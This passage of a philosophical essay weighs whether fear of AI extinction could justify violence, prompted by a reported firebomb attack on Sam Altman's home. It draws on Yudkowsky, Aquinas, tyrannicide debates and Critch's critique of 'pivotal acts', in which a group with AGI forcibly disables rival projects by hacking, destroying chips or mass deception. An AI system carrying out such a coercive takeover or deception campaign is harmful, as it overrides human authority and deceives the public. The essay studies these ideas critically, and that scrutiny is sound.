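He was also carrying a three-part document, and he had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In the part titled "Your Last Warning" he wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" because he was urging others to kill. He also listed names and addresses of people he took to be AI executives, board members and investors. Another part was about "our impending extinction". The last was a letter for Altman to read if he lived, in which he called Altman's survival "a sign from the divine" that Altman should redeem himself.

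Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. News reports often omit this condition. The heavier state charges include two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, and carry 19 years to life.

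He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he was having a mental health crisis and that the case was a "property crime, at best". The district attorney called it a targeted attack, as WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. Ward said he had been in acute psychosis but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according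 to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". The campaign group PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organization but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), none explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Altman wrote that fear about AI "is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* (2026) reports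 that gunfire also struck his home a few days later, but gives no motive.

### Does believing in extinction commit anyone to violence?

Some critics of the AI safety movement saw the attack as its logical result. They argue that anyone who really believed a few companies were about to kill their children would do anything to stop them, so people in the movement either don't believe it or secretly approve of the man with the firebomb. Some also treat this implication as a reason to reject the belief.

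That last step is a bad argument, as Yudkowsky pointed out in an essay he published after the attack. Whether superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how such systems work, not on what a frightened person might do after hearing about it.

Yudkowsky answers the accusation of inconsistency by arguing that private violence would not prevent extinction. A ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in San Francisco. If the head of one laboratory tried to close it, the owners would replace him. If the owners agreed with him, the researchers would move to a rival, and the rival would buy the chips. No single researcher is essential either, because someone else would make the same discovery a few months later.

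He compares the would-be attacker to a parent who asks how sure he must be that his child has terminal cancer before he starts killing puppies. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so it doesn't matter how sure the parent is.

Several readers thought the comparison unfair, with some justification, because AI executives are involved in AI development, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. An assassin might hope only to delay a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky himself allows that cutting AI research would gain a little time. On an expected-value calculation, even a short delay is very valuable. If extinction were otherwise certain, postponing it by one day would give 8.2 billion people another day each, or about 22 million years of life in total.

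He therefore has to claim that violence makes things worse, not just that it fails to stop AI, and he does. He says attacks frighten the public and discredit the people asking for a treaty, the only thing he thinks could work. He adds that some supporters of faster AI development had been taunting their opponents for not turning violent, and he advises young activists to ask themselves why.

The evidence on this is mixed. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Non-violent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. These results favour peaceful campaigning, but they don't show that violence harms a movement much. Reading about a violent protest is also very different from reading that someone tried to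 burn down a man's house. Yudkowsky's prediction is still plausible, because few legislators want to seem to be meeting an assassin's demands.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

Since Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to bomb data centers, he also has to explain how that differs from a private firebombing. He answers that lawful force, when it works as it should, is "predictable and avoidable". It comes from a short list of known sources, such as the country, the state and the city, and an ordinary person can learn their rules and avoid violence by following them, for example by paying taxes. He grants that such laws can be terribly unjust, but says people who live under them can at least arrange their lives to stay safe. He wants Altman to have that security too, with only the law to fear, and he wants the law to forbid everyone, including Altman, to build a superintelligence.

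This account describes very well what is frightening about private violence, but it doesn't fully distinguish it from state force, because a protection racket can also be predictable and avoidable. A disciplined gang could announce that it will attack any laboratory that trains a model above a certain size and leave everyone else alone. Some governments also use force capriciously, and one reader cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I as a case where the rebels kept to the rules better than the king did. Yudkowsky can answer that if one gang may do this, so may a hundred others with different rules, and then nobody can learn them all. But that doesn't explain what would be wrong with a single gang.

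### Would it be right if it worked?

Readers of the essay soon asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it *were* practical. Yudkowsky reportedly denied having said so and referred people to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which he wrote in 2008.

He argues there that natural selection favoured people who gained power while sincerely believing that they were serving the group. A young revolutionary sees that the rulers are corrupt and really does expect to do better, but behaves much as they did once he has replaced them. So a person's brain would be inclined to conclude that he ought to kill or seize power for everyone's good, whether or not that was true. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He concludes that a consequentialist who knows this about himself will get better results by refusing to murder even for the good of the tribe, including when he thinks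 he has found an exception.

The accused man's letter to Altman fits this picture well, since it allowed him to treat even the failure of his plan as a sign in its favour. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, though, the letter is better evidence of his illness than of human nature.

To see where the answers differ, we have to stipulate that the killing would prevent the catastrophe. Suppose that an engineer working alone has discovered how to build a superintelligence, which she sincerely but wrongly believes will be safe. The method exists only in her head, and nobody else would find it for a century. The police won't act. A man is considering killing her in her sleep. If he does, humanity will survive and nobody will ever suspect him.

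The objection that violence doesn't work doesn't apply to this case, because none of the facts it relied on hold here. In his older essay, Yudkowsky considers a similar puzzle about killing one person to save five. He replies that he can't be in the position the puzzle describes, because a human being who feels certain of such things isn't entitled to that certainty. But he concedes that an artificial mind with no tendency to be corrupted by power would be right to kill the one. For an absolutist, the man would be murdering an innocent woman whether he was deluded or perfectly well informed.

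| Who is deciding | "It doesn't work" | Yudkowsky's fixed rule | Absolute prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person today, relying on his own forecast | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A human in the engineer case | No objection left | Wrong, since he can't know what the case says he knows | Wrong |
| An unbiased mind in the engineer case | No objection left | Right | Wrong |

Yudkowsky's rule is a good one for people to live by, but the bias alone isn't enough to justify it. Suppose the man admits that 999 out of a thousand people who feel as sure as he does are deluded. In an expected-value calculation, his one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8.2 billion people is still worth 8.2 million lives, against one. Knowing that he is probably wrong gives him no reason to hold back unless the other 999 would do damage on a similar scale, for instance by destroying the political conditions a treaty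 depends on. So the fixed rule depends on the same forecast about backlash as the claim that violence doesn't work.

The absolute prohibition does not depend on such a forecast, but in the engineer case its defender has to accept that the man should let everyone die if killing the engineer is the only way to prevent it.

### Aquinas on private killing

Many people will think the sleeping engineer is a loaded example because she is innocent. Some activists think the real executives know what they are risking and go on anyway. If the executives are guilty of a grave wrong, the rule about innocents doesn't obviously protect them.

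In the third article of his discussion of killing in the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether a private individual may kill a man who has done wrong, and answers no. He argues that killing a criminal can be lawful only because it serves the safety of the whole community, as a surgeon may cut off a diseased limb for the sake of the body. Just as only someone who has charge of the patient may decide to amputate, only someone with public authority, who has charge of the community, may decide to put a criminal to death.

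Aquinas answers an objection very close to the activist's reasoning, that we praise a private person for doing something useful to the common good, and that killing evildoers is useful. He replies that anyone may do what benefits the community provided that it harms nobody. If it harms somebody, the decision belongs to whoever has the right to judge what one member should lose for the good of all. Another objection is that a criminal is like a wild beast, which anyone may kill. He replies that a guilty man, unlike a wolf, can't be recognised by his appearance, so somebody has to try him.

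This fills a gap in Yudkowsky's account. The well-organised gang does wrong, however clear its rules are, because nobody has entrusted it with the care of the people it threatens. Aquinas's reply about harm also seems to rule out much private sabotage. A man who breaks into a laboratory and smashes the chips harms their owner on his own judgement. He would have a better defence if he cut the power to an AI system that was attacking people at that moment, since private people may ward off an attack.

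None of this justifies throwing the firebomb. Prosecutors say it endangered a guard, who was clearly innocent. A private person can claim to have been defending humanity only if any death was a side effect of stopping an attack, but a man who writes that he has attempted to kill someone has said that death was his aim.

### Tyrants

The same tradition has debated one possible exception for centuries, the killing of a tyrant. The debate matters here because the activist's final argument is to ask what anyone should do when the legal authorities refuse to act.

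Aquinas wavered on whether private people may kill a tyrant. In an early commentary on Lombard's *Sentences*, he discusses Cicero's praise for the killers of Julius Caesar. He takes Cicero to mean a ruler who had seized power by force against his subjects' will, when they had no higher authority to appeal to, and he seems to accept the praise in such a case. In *On Kingship*, written later, he warns against letting private people decide. He argues that wicked men are readier than good ones to risk killing a ruler, and that they find a just king as burdensome as a tyrant. He wants the community to act through public authority and, if that is impossible, to pray. His argument resembles Yudkowsky's, but it concerns the kind of person who volunteers for assassination, not a flaw in everyone.

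In 1407 assassins working for John, Duke of Burgundy, killed his rival Louis of Orléans, the French king's brother, in a Paris street. The theologian Jean Petit defended the duke by arguing that it is lawful to kill a tyrant. In July 1415 the Church's Council of Constance condemned, without naming Petit, the proposition that any vassal or subject may and should kill any tyrant, even by ambush or flattery, in breach of an oath, and without waiting for a judge's sentence.

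That proposition is sweeping, and later writers argued that a more careful one might survive. The Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana, in *De rege* (1599), thought that a private man could kill a tyrant if the people had no way to assemble and if public opinion and learned men agreed that he was one. He also doubted that any pope had approved the decree. After a Catholic zealot stabbed Henry IV of France to death in 1610, the Paris court had Mariana's book burned, though the killer reportedly said that he had never read it. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, was more cautious in *Defensio fidei* (1613). He let a private citizen kill a usurper with no title to rule if the tyranny was plain, there was no superior to appeal to and the killing would not lead to something worse. But he did not let a private person kill a lawful king as punishment for governing badly.

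Even Suárez's version wouldn't extend to AI executives on the ground that they rule over everyone's survival without any title. A company director in California has superiors, including courts, regulators and a legislature that could close his business. Activists will object that these authorities refuse to do so, but a legislature that hears the warnings and remains unconvinced has made a judgement, perhaps a disastrous one, and activists can still appeal to it. The modern Catechism, in paragraph 2243, allows armed resistance only to oppression by political authority, and only when the violation of fundamental rights is "certain, grave, and prolonged".

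### Who answers for the attacker?

If the prosecutors are right, "Your Last Warning" urged other people to kill. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American law can punish such speech only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Catholic teaching assigns responsibility much more broadly. Under paragraph 1868 of the Catechism, people share in another's sin by ordering, advising, praising or approving it. By that standard, anyone who cheered the firebomb online shares in the wrong. So does someone who taunts activists into violence to discredit them, and he is arguably worse, since his plan depends on the crime happening.

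A researcher who says that there is a 50% chance of extinction does none of these things. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who puts the chance at about 50% by 2050, debated the point with the AI engineer John Alioto in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*. Alioto complained that people like Shapira can follow a long chain of events from today's AI to the end of the world, yet can't see the short step from talk of airstrikes to somebody's violence. He didn't want to blame anyone for a stranger's crime. Shapira answered that every enforceable treaty is backed by force as a last resort, and that proposing one is not a call for violence.

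Alioto is right that the step is foreseeable. If millions of people hear that AI may kill them all, a few of them will be ill or violent. But foreseeing a crime isn't intending it, and double effect, though not devised for this case, offers a way to judge the warning. Telling people honestly about a danger is a good act. The speaker doesn't want the violence, and it doesn't help him warn anyone. The remaining questions are whether his reason is weighty enough and whether he has taken care. If he sincerely thinks that billions of lives are at risk, his reason is about as weighty as a reason can be. Care means giving the estimate he holds, saying what it covers, leaving out home addresses and responding to people who begin to talk about weapons. Someone who inflates the estimate to get attention loses this defence, because he is no longer just telling people the truth as he sees it.

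Aquinas gives similar advice in discussing scandal, which he defines as saying or doing something wrong that gives another person an occasion to sin. When people stumble over a sound teaching out of weakness or ignorance, a teacher who isn't strictly bound to speak should hold it back until he has explained it. After that, he needn't stay silent because some people still insist on misunderstanding. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that the leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, but that nobody can expect them to succeed every time.

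The reasons people give when they ask others not to attack AI developers also matter. Some people in AI safety reportedly said that trying to murder Altman was evil, but doubted that saying so would persuade anyone contemplating terrorism. They may be right. But someone who is told only that an attack wouldn't work may look for a plan that would, so anyone who thinks the killing would be wrong even if it worked should say that too.

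## Pivotal acts: one group stopping all rival AI projects

Yudkowsky argues that private violence fails because no attack could stop AI development everywhere. A group controlling a sufficiently powerful AI might overcome that obstacle. It could try to shut down every competing project in the world at once, perhaps without killing anyone.

### What the term covers

*Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to do reliably what its makers intend.) The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a few cards are superintelligences, some good and some fatal. Raising the share of good ones from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

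Some of the examples don't involve attacking anyone. One is an AI that copies fifty researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each 10,000 years to work on alignment in one year. Another is making some humans far more intelligent than anyone alive today. Other examples involve preventing hostile superintelligences, which could mean stopping the people who might build them. The definition classifies acts only by their consequences, so calling an act pivotal doesn't tell us whether it is right.

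The best-known argument for stopping rivals is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. He argues that because specialised chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading group being able to. If the leading groups all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Building a weak, harmless AI wouldn't help either, because somebody else would build a strong one. He concludes that whoever has AGI first must use it for some large task that prevents others from building a deadly one.

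His usual example of such a task is "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate it, and that it would be a poor choice because tiny machines hunting for chips worldwide would be needlessly hard to align. He intends it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He also uses it because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of ideas the public will tolerate, and he can truthfully deny that he is proposing this one. He admits that he couldn't deny it truthfully if burning the chips were the smallest act that would work.

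Yudkowsky therefore held that somebody must do something about as drastic as destroying the world's chips, but he did not endorse that particular act. He also did not tell any existing company to attempt something like it, since he spends most of his list explaining why nobody is on course to build an AI safe enough to use for this.

The example also leaves out that factories would make new chips afterwards, and that the group would have to keep stopping the factories until the danger had passed.

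### Critch's objections and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised such plans in two 2022 posts. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with AGI should forcibly shut down the others. By force he meant methods such as hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware without directly hurting people, mass media campaigns and threats.

Critch accepts most of the premises of the argument for pivotal acts. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group builds it safely while other projects continue, one of those projects will probably be fatal. But he denies that the first group must therefore attack the rest, because others can act too. He thinks the group will probably have other startling capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help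 bring in regulation.

Critch also thinks that the intention to perform a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to attack other companies, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI to pursue his own idea of the greater good. Rivals who heard of the plan would be frightened and would hurry to get there first. If Critch is right, this intention can cause deaths even if nobody carries it out, whereas Kavka argued that an unexecuted intention to retaliate can save lives.

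Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, and he doesn't object to destroying hardware to do it, but he thinks AI laboratories should not plan to build the means. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it. He thinks a process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would seem to be planning a takeover. He concedes that it would require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict success.

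Yudkowsky replied under the post, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's version seemed milder only because it was vague. He has a point, since a country that refuses inspection faces much the same coercion from ten governments as from one company. But a company acting in secret lacks the checks that ten governments can place on one another.

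Other defenders of pivotal acts point out that a laboratory that renounces force may be "safer" only in the sense that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself. If a careless competitor carries on, a catastrophe may be no less likely to happen. This is a good reply to Critch if only results matter, but a much weaker one to someone who accepts Augustine's distinction between doing a wrong and failing to prevent one.

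People were still linking to Critch's post in 2025, but the prominent proposals of 2025 and 2026 give the task to governments. Yudkowsky's institute drafted a treaty for the worldwide halt that he had treated in 2022 as the only exception to his argument. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how frightened states behave, those states would probably attack a group preparing a pivotal act before it was ready. The original dispute remains unsettled because no such treaty exists, and someone who expects none will still ask what the first group with AGI should do.

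### What the group would be choosing

Critch and Yudkowsky argue mainly about consequences, so what follows is an inference from the traditional rules about an act's object. A plan to disable chips doesn't require anyone to die, so it isn't direct killing, and nothing on the Second Vatican Council's list of intrinsically evil acts describes it. Opponents of pivotal acts therefore can't rule them all out by citing the prohibition on murder.

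Destroying all the chips at once would still foreseeably kill patients, because hospitals and emergency services use computers that depend on the same chips, directly or through data centers. Under the four conditions of double effect, the group would have to spare whatever machines it could. It should also warn people if possible, although a warning would give rivals time to hide their chips or use their own AI first.

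Augustine permits silence, so the group might keep its plan secret without lying. But a company that tells investors and recruits that it is building a product, while it prepares to disable its competitors, is deceiving them. Many of its engineers might not know what they were making. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV warns that researchers who look only at their own sector risk cooperating, perhaps unknowingly, with projects that fuel new forms of dominance. An AI that flooded the world with posts from invented citizens would also be lying on its owners' behalf. If the posts were persuasive enough to end AI research everywhere, they might come close to the attempts to "coerce the spirit" that the Council condemned.

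Coercion is not always wrong, since police and courts use it every day, but it requires authority, and this is the weakest point of pivotal acts. Aquinas's objection to private killers applies here too, because a company that disables everyone's chips decides what others should lose for the good of the world without having charge of the world. A government would have authority over laboratories in its own territory, but not over those elsewhere.

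Leo makes a similar point when he calls for AI to be "disarmed". He wants to discredit the assumption "that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He was writing about the race for geopolitical and commercial dominance, and the owner of the first AGI would be the clearest case of that assumption. Two other passages of *Magnifica Humanitas* seem to apply even more directly, although neither discusses pivotal acts:

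- In section 107 Leo says that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". He means the ethical values that companies build into their systems, which he wants people to debate openly. A group that used its AI to decide who else may build one would also impose its own judgement on everyone, however good that judgement was. Leo isn't against slowing down, since the same section asks for politics capable of slowing things when everything is accelerating.
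- In section 213 he says that the "civilization of love", a society built on justice and charity, will not arise from "a single or spectacular gesture". He is encouraging people who feel too small to matter, and he contrasts the gesture with many small acts of fidelity.

The passage on the few supports the objection about authority. The line about the spectacular gesture proves much less, because someone could agree that no single act creates a good society and still believe that a single act could prevent its destruction.

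An advocate can reply that nobody has authority over the whole world, so if stopping AI requires such authority, nobody may ever stop it. But governments can act together and lend an alliance their authority over their own territories, as in Critch's pivotal process. If they refuse, the advocate needs a justification that doesn't depend on public authority.

### From a loaf of bread to every chip

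The best such justification is Aquinas's teaching on extreme need (*Summa*, II-II, q. 66, a. 7). He argues that God provided material things to meet human needs, and that the division of property is a human arrangement that can't override this purpose. Ordinarily each owner decides how to share what he has left over. But when someone is in obvious and urgent danger and there is no other remedy, he may take what he needs from another person's goods, openly or in secret. Aquinas says that this is not, properly speaking, theft, and that a person may do the same for a neighbour in need.

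This helps the advocate's case. The starving man doesn't need a judge's permission, and a rescuer may act on his behalf. Since the taking isn't theft, nobody is doing evil so that good may come. *Magnifica Humanitas* also repeats that the Christian tradition has never treated private property as absolute, and it counts algorithms and technological infrastructure among the goods meant for everyone. If one man's hunger can override a baker's claim to a loaf, it seems odd that humanity's survival couldn't override a company's claim to its chips.

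The difference between taking and destroying isn't a serious obstacle. Suppose a fire is spreading through a village, and a man pulls down his neighbour's barn to make a gap the flames can't cross. Aquinas's reasoning appears to cover him, even though he doesn't use the barn as the hungry man uses the bread, because the barn still serves the needs of people in danger.

The danger from AI is less obvious, however, than a fire in a village or a man's starvation. A baker who refuses to feed a starving man is being unreasonable, but many AI researchers share a data center owner's doubt that AI will kill everyone. Even at the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, the catastrophe probably won't happen, so it is hard to call the need obvious. There may also be another remedy. Critch argues that demonstrations of what AI can do could persuade governments to regulate it.

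Later moralists added that a person may not take goods from an owner who is in the same need. A hospital that relies on its chips to keep patients alive could be in that position, and a group that burned every chip on Earth would have no way of asking each owner about their need.

Extreme need also ends. Once the hungry man has eaten, he has no further claim on the baker. A group that stopped all rivals would have to control the manufacture and use of chips for years, as if the man had taken over every bakery and decided who could bake. Aquinas's article justifies taking a thing, but it doesn't give anyone the right to govern other people.

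It could justify something narrower. If an AI had escaped from a laboratory, was spreading through data centers and shutting down water supplies, and no government could respond in time, a company able to disable the infected machines could do so without asking the owners. The danger would be plain to everyone, and the company's power would last only as long as the emergency. This would be close to the emergency capability that Critch wants humanity to have, but it would not be a pivotal act, because other companies could start building AI again the next day.

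### Building the danger in order to end it

A group has to build a powerful AI before it can perform a pivotal act with one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that even a safe system of this sort would be *able* to kill everybody, and compares it to a nuclear core that melts down unless people actively maintain its design. He also says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He says this to show how little he asks of alignment, and he thinks a team that got that far could probably reduce the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

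The builder can easily meet some of the conditions of double effect. He doesn't want anyone to die, and deaths would not help his plan, even though the abilities that make his system useful also make it dangerous. But if he used the danger to frighten rivals into giving up, the risk to the public would become one of his means.

It is less clear whether building the system is a good or neutral act in itself. Training an AI is usually harmless, but Benanti condemns building systems that nobody can control. The builder will answer that he intends to control his, but he must have good grounds for thinking he can, and no safer way of getting the same result.

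Proportionate reason is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose, generously, that the pivotal act is certain to work if the AI doesn't kill everyone first, and that it removes all other risk of extinction. The builder then lowers the overall risk only if his system is less likely to cause extinction than the rest of the world would be without it. Yudkowsky thinks death is nearly certain on the present course, so for him even a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone is an improvement. For someone who accepts the survey median of 10%, the same system would multiply the risk by five. If the pivotal act had only a 50% chance of working, the system would lower this person's estimate of the risk only if its chance of killing everyone were below about 5.3%.

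Nobody can measure either number. Yudkowsky stresses that a team can't learn by trial and error at this level, because a fatal mistake leaves nobody to try again. The builder would therefore be comparing a guess about his own system with a guess about everybody else's, and he has a stake in the answer.

Even a favourable comparison wouldn't settle whether the act is justified, because the builder would be like a surgeon deciding on a dangerous operation for 8.2 billion people, most of whom have never heard of him. His competitors are already putting those people at risk without asking, but that doesn't give him their permission.

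### "A rival would be worse"

Many developers could offer the more modest defence that they have no plan to stop anybody, but that if they hold back, someone less careful will build the dangerous system first. The reasoning here is again inferred from the rules.

On Yudkowsky's account, this defence is incomplete. If five more groups catch up within two years, the careful developer's win does little good unless he uses his AI to stop them. So he is either preparing a pivotal act after all or relying on progress being slow enough for a responsible leader to set standards that others follow. The second may be a reasonable hope, but he should say which he means.

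The rival's conduct matters to proportion, because a risk that exists anyway is not wholly the developer's doing. But by joining the race, the developer may change how the rival behaves. Suppose that a rival working alone would build a system with a 10% chance of causing extinction. A more careful developer, whose system would have a 6% chance, then enters the race, and each is equally likely to finish first. If the rival hurries and its risk rises to 12%, the average risk is 9%, slightly lower than before. If the rival hurries more and its risk rises to 15%, the average is 10.5%, and the careful developer has made things worse by competing. Believing that he is more careful than his rivals, as they may well believe of themselves, is therefore not enough to justify racing. He also needs to estimate how they will react.

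If the developer's project would be reckless even after allowing for all this, he cannot excuse it by pointing to his rival under Augustine's rule against sinning to prevent a greater sin. The rule does not forbid him to compete if his own work is safe enough to justify without comparing it to the rival's.

A developer who is racing only because of a rival should welcome an agreement that binds them both, provided inspectors can verify it. If he would carry on even after the rival stopped, he has another reason for racing.

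## Whether a great enough catastrophe lifts the prohibition

The case of the only engineer who knew how to build a superintelligence was an imperfect test of the absolute prohibition, because she was creating the danger and the man who considered killing her had no public authority. A proper test needs a case without these complications.

Suppose that an AI system will kill everyone on Earth tonight. Its makers linked it to a heart monitor that a technician wears, and it will shut down permanently if her heart stops. Nobody can remove the monitor, fool it or stop the system in any other way. The technician is asleep at home and knows nothing about the arrangement. An official with lawful authority knows all of this for certain, and he can save humanity only by having her killed.

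He would be using her death as a means, and she is innocent on any definition, so an absolutist has to say that he may not kill her. The case is harder than most puzzles of this kind because she will die tonight whatever he does, so killing her takes only a few hours of life from her. That doesn't settle whether he may kill her, since in McMahan's example of the man about to be murdered, nearly everyone thinks that a bystander still may not shoot him for his organs. But it does make it much harder to complain on her behalf that she is losing her life for other people's sake.

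Under the traditional rules, she couldn't even volunteer to die. Suicide is on the Second Vatican Council's list, and since only her death would stop the system, she would be choosing death as a means. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is different, because he shields his friends with his body and would be glad to survive. Augustine excused Samson for pulling a temple down on himself, but only because Augustine supposed that God had secretly commanded it.

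### Anscombe on Hiroshima and the corrupt mind

In 1956 Oxford gave an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe opposed the degree and explained why in a pamphlet, "Mr Truman's Degree". She imagines someone asking whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people from a frightful disaster, or a million if a thousand is not enough. She comments only that people who never hear such arguments will hardly believe that anyone makes them.

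Anscombe agrees that the atomic bombs probably saved a great many lives, given the conditions, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. But she points out that the Allies had helped to create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender. Truman could have offered terms instead, and he could overlook that option only by treating an Allied policy as something that couldn't be changed. For her, choosing to kill innocent people as a means is always murder, however many lives it saves. She sarcastically states the contrary principle as "every fool can be as much of a knave as suits him," a line reproduced in the de Nicola Center for Ethics and Culture's *Elizabeth Anscombe*.

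Her point about conditions applies well to AI. A government that says it must either kill a rival's researchers or face extinction should check whether it reached that position by refusing to negotiate. Her point doesn't help in the technician case, where the official has no third option.

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) Anscombe refuses to discuss such cases. If someone thinks in advance that it is open to question whether to have an innocent person judicially executed, she does not want to argue with him, because "he shows a corrupt mind". People often leave out the parenthesis that follows, where she says that someone who thinks so in the concrete situation is "merely a normally tempted human being". She condemns a settled policy of leaving the question open, but is much gentler with the frightened official. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) notes that she thought the prohibition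 was strict so that nobody would be tempted "by fear or hope of consequences".

A refusal to argue gives a doubter no reason to change his mind, but Anscombe also had a reason for distrusting imaginary emergencies. She thought people who agree to do something terrible in a far-fetched example become readier to do it, or to praise others for it, when no such emergency exists. Leo XIV has a similar worry in section 208 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, about the "unthinkable" becoming acceptable for the sake of "utility or security". Both claims about how people behave are plausible. Someone who grants that the official may kill the technician might well find it easier to approve of killing six engineers on a 10% forecast. This is a good reason to be careful with the example, though it doesn't show that the official would be wrong.

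### Geach and trust in providence

The philosopher Peter Geach, Anscombe's husband, tried to supply the missing argument in *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969). He first asks how far the argument can go without appealing to God. He argues that virtues are habits nobody can sensibly want to lack, and that a person who plans to be just unless the consequences are too bad does not have the habit. So a virtuous person will not be ready in advance to murder. But somebody may protest, "Suppose the price of your precious integrity is a most fearful disaster!" Geach thinks neither Aristotle nor his modern followers have answered this objection.

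His own answer runs as follows:

1. If God exists and acts by choice, it is reasonable to think that he governs people by commands.
2. Everyone can see that practices such as lying and infanticide are generally bad, so bad that people had better not even consider them.
3. Nobody is a competent judge of when to make an exception in his own case. Everyone is biased, and knows too little about the present and even less about the future.
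4. Unless that general knowledge is itself God's way of announcing an absolute ban, he has left most people with no commands on these matters, which would be absurd.
5. So the ban is absolute, and it binds people who don't recognise where it comes from, just as a No Parking sign binds a driver who thinks a neighbour put it up.

Geach also argues that it is irrational to weigh some benefit against obedience to God, because every good or evil that happens to anyone comes through God's providence. He adds that God can ensure that nobody has to choose between two forbidden acts except through their own fault.

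Geach's argument is weakest where it moves from "generally bad" to "never". God might have announced a rule with an exception for the end of the world. Geach would reply that nobody could be trusted to recognise when the exception applied, but in the technician's case the official has perfect knowledge. Geach can still say that the case could not arise under providence, or that the official should not disobey God even to save the world. A believer may find that convincing. Geach does not claim that an unbeliever should, since he aims to show that belief in God gives someone rational grounds for a different moral code.

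An official can trust providence here without predicting a rescue. In "War and Murder" Anscombe imagines people who would massacre cities to defeat Russia having to tell God that they broke his law "lest your Church fail", because they did not believe his promises. Those promises concern the Church and the people given to Christ. They don't guarantee that the human species will survive any particular night, and Christians have always expected history to end. The official who refuses is therefore leaving to God an outcome that he might have secured himself, and he may not know whether anyone will survive.

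### Absolutes without God

Secular defenders of absolute rules have to do without this trust. According to McPherson's *Moral Absolutes and Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism*, Anscombe herself doubted that an ethics of human flourishing could support such rules, since in a hard case someone will always say that people need something they can get only through injustice. Alasdair MacIntyre agreed, and he read Dostoevsky's line that everything is permissible without God as a prediction of what apparently good people would do, such as bombing Dresden and Hiroshima, rather than of the crimes of the obviously wicked.

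The philosopher Sabina Lovibond disagrees and defends absolute prohibitions without any divine promise. She admits that anyone who treats even one requirement as absolute will sooner or later face a disaster because of it. She writes that some people still keep to the morality they acknowledge without hope that things will turn out well, perhaps because they have become attached to their post. Stuart Hampshire argued that certain acts would destroy a way of life a person aspires to, and that once people do them, every other restraint seems to be in danger.

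McPherson objects that a fear of moral collapse is a fear about consequences, so it can't explain why the rule holds regardless of consequences. The objection is sound, and it is stronger in the case of extinction, because no way of life would be left to protect. Lovibond's picture holds up better, since a person can keep the rule to the very end. But it describes people who keep the rule without giving the official a reason to be one of them.

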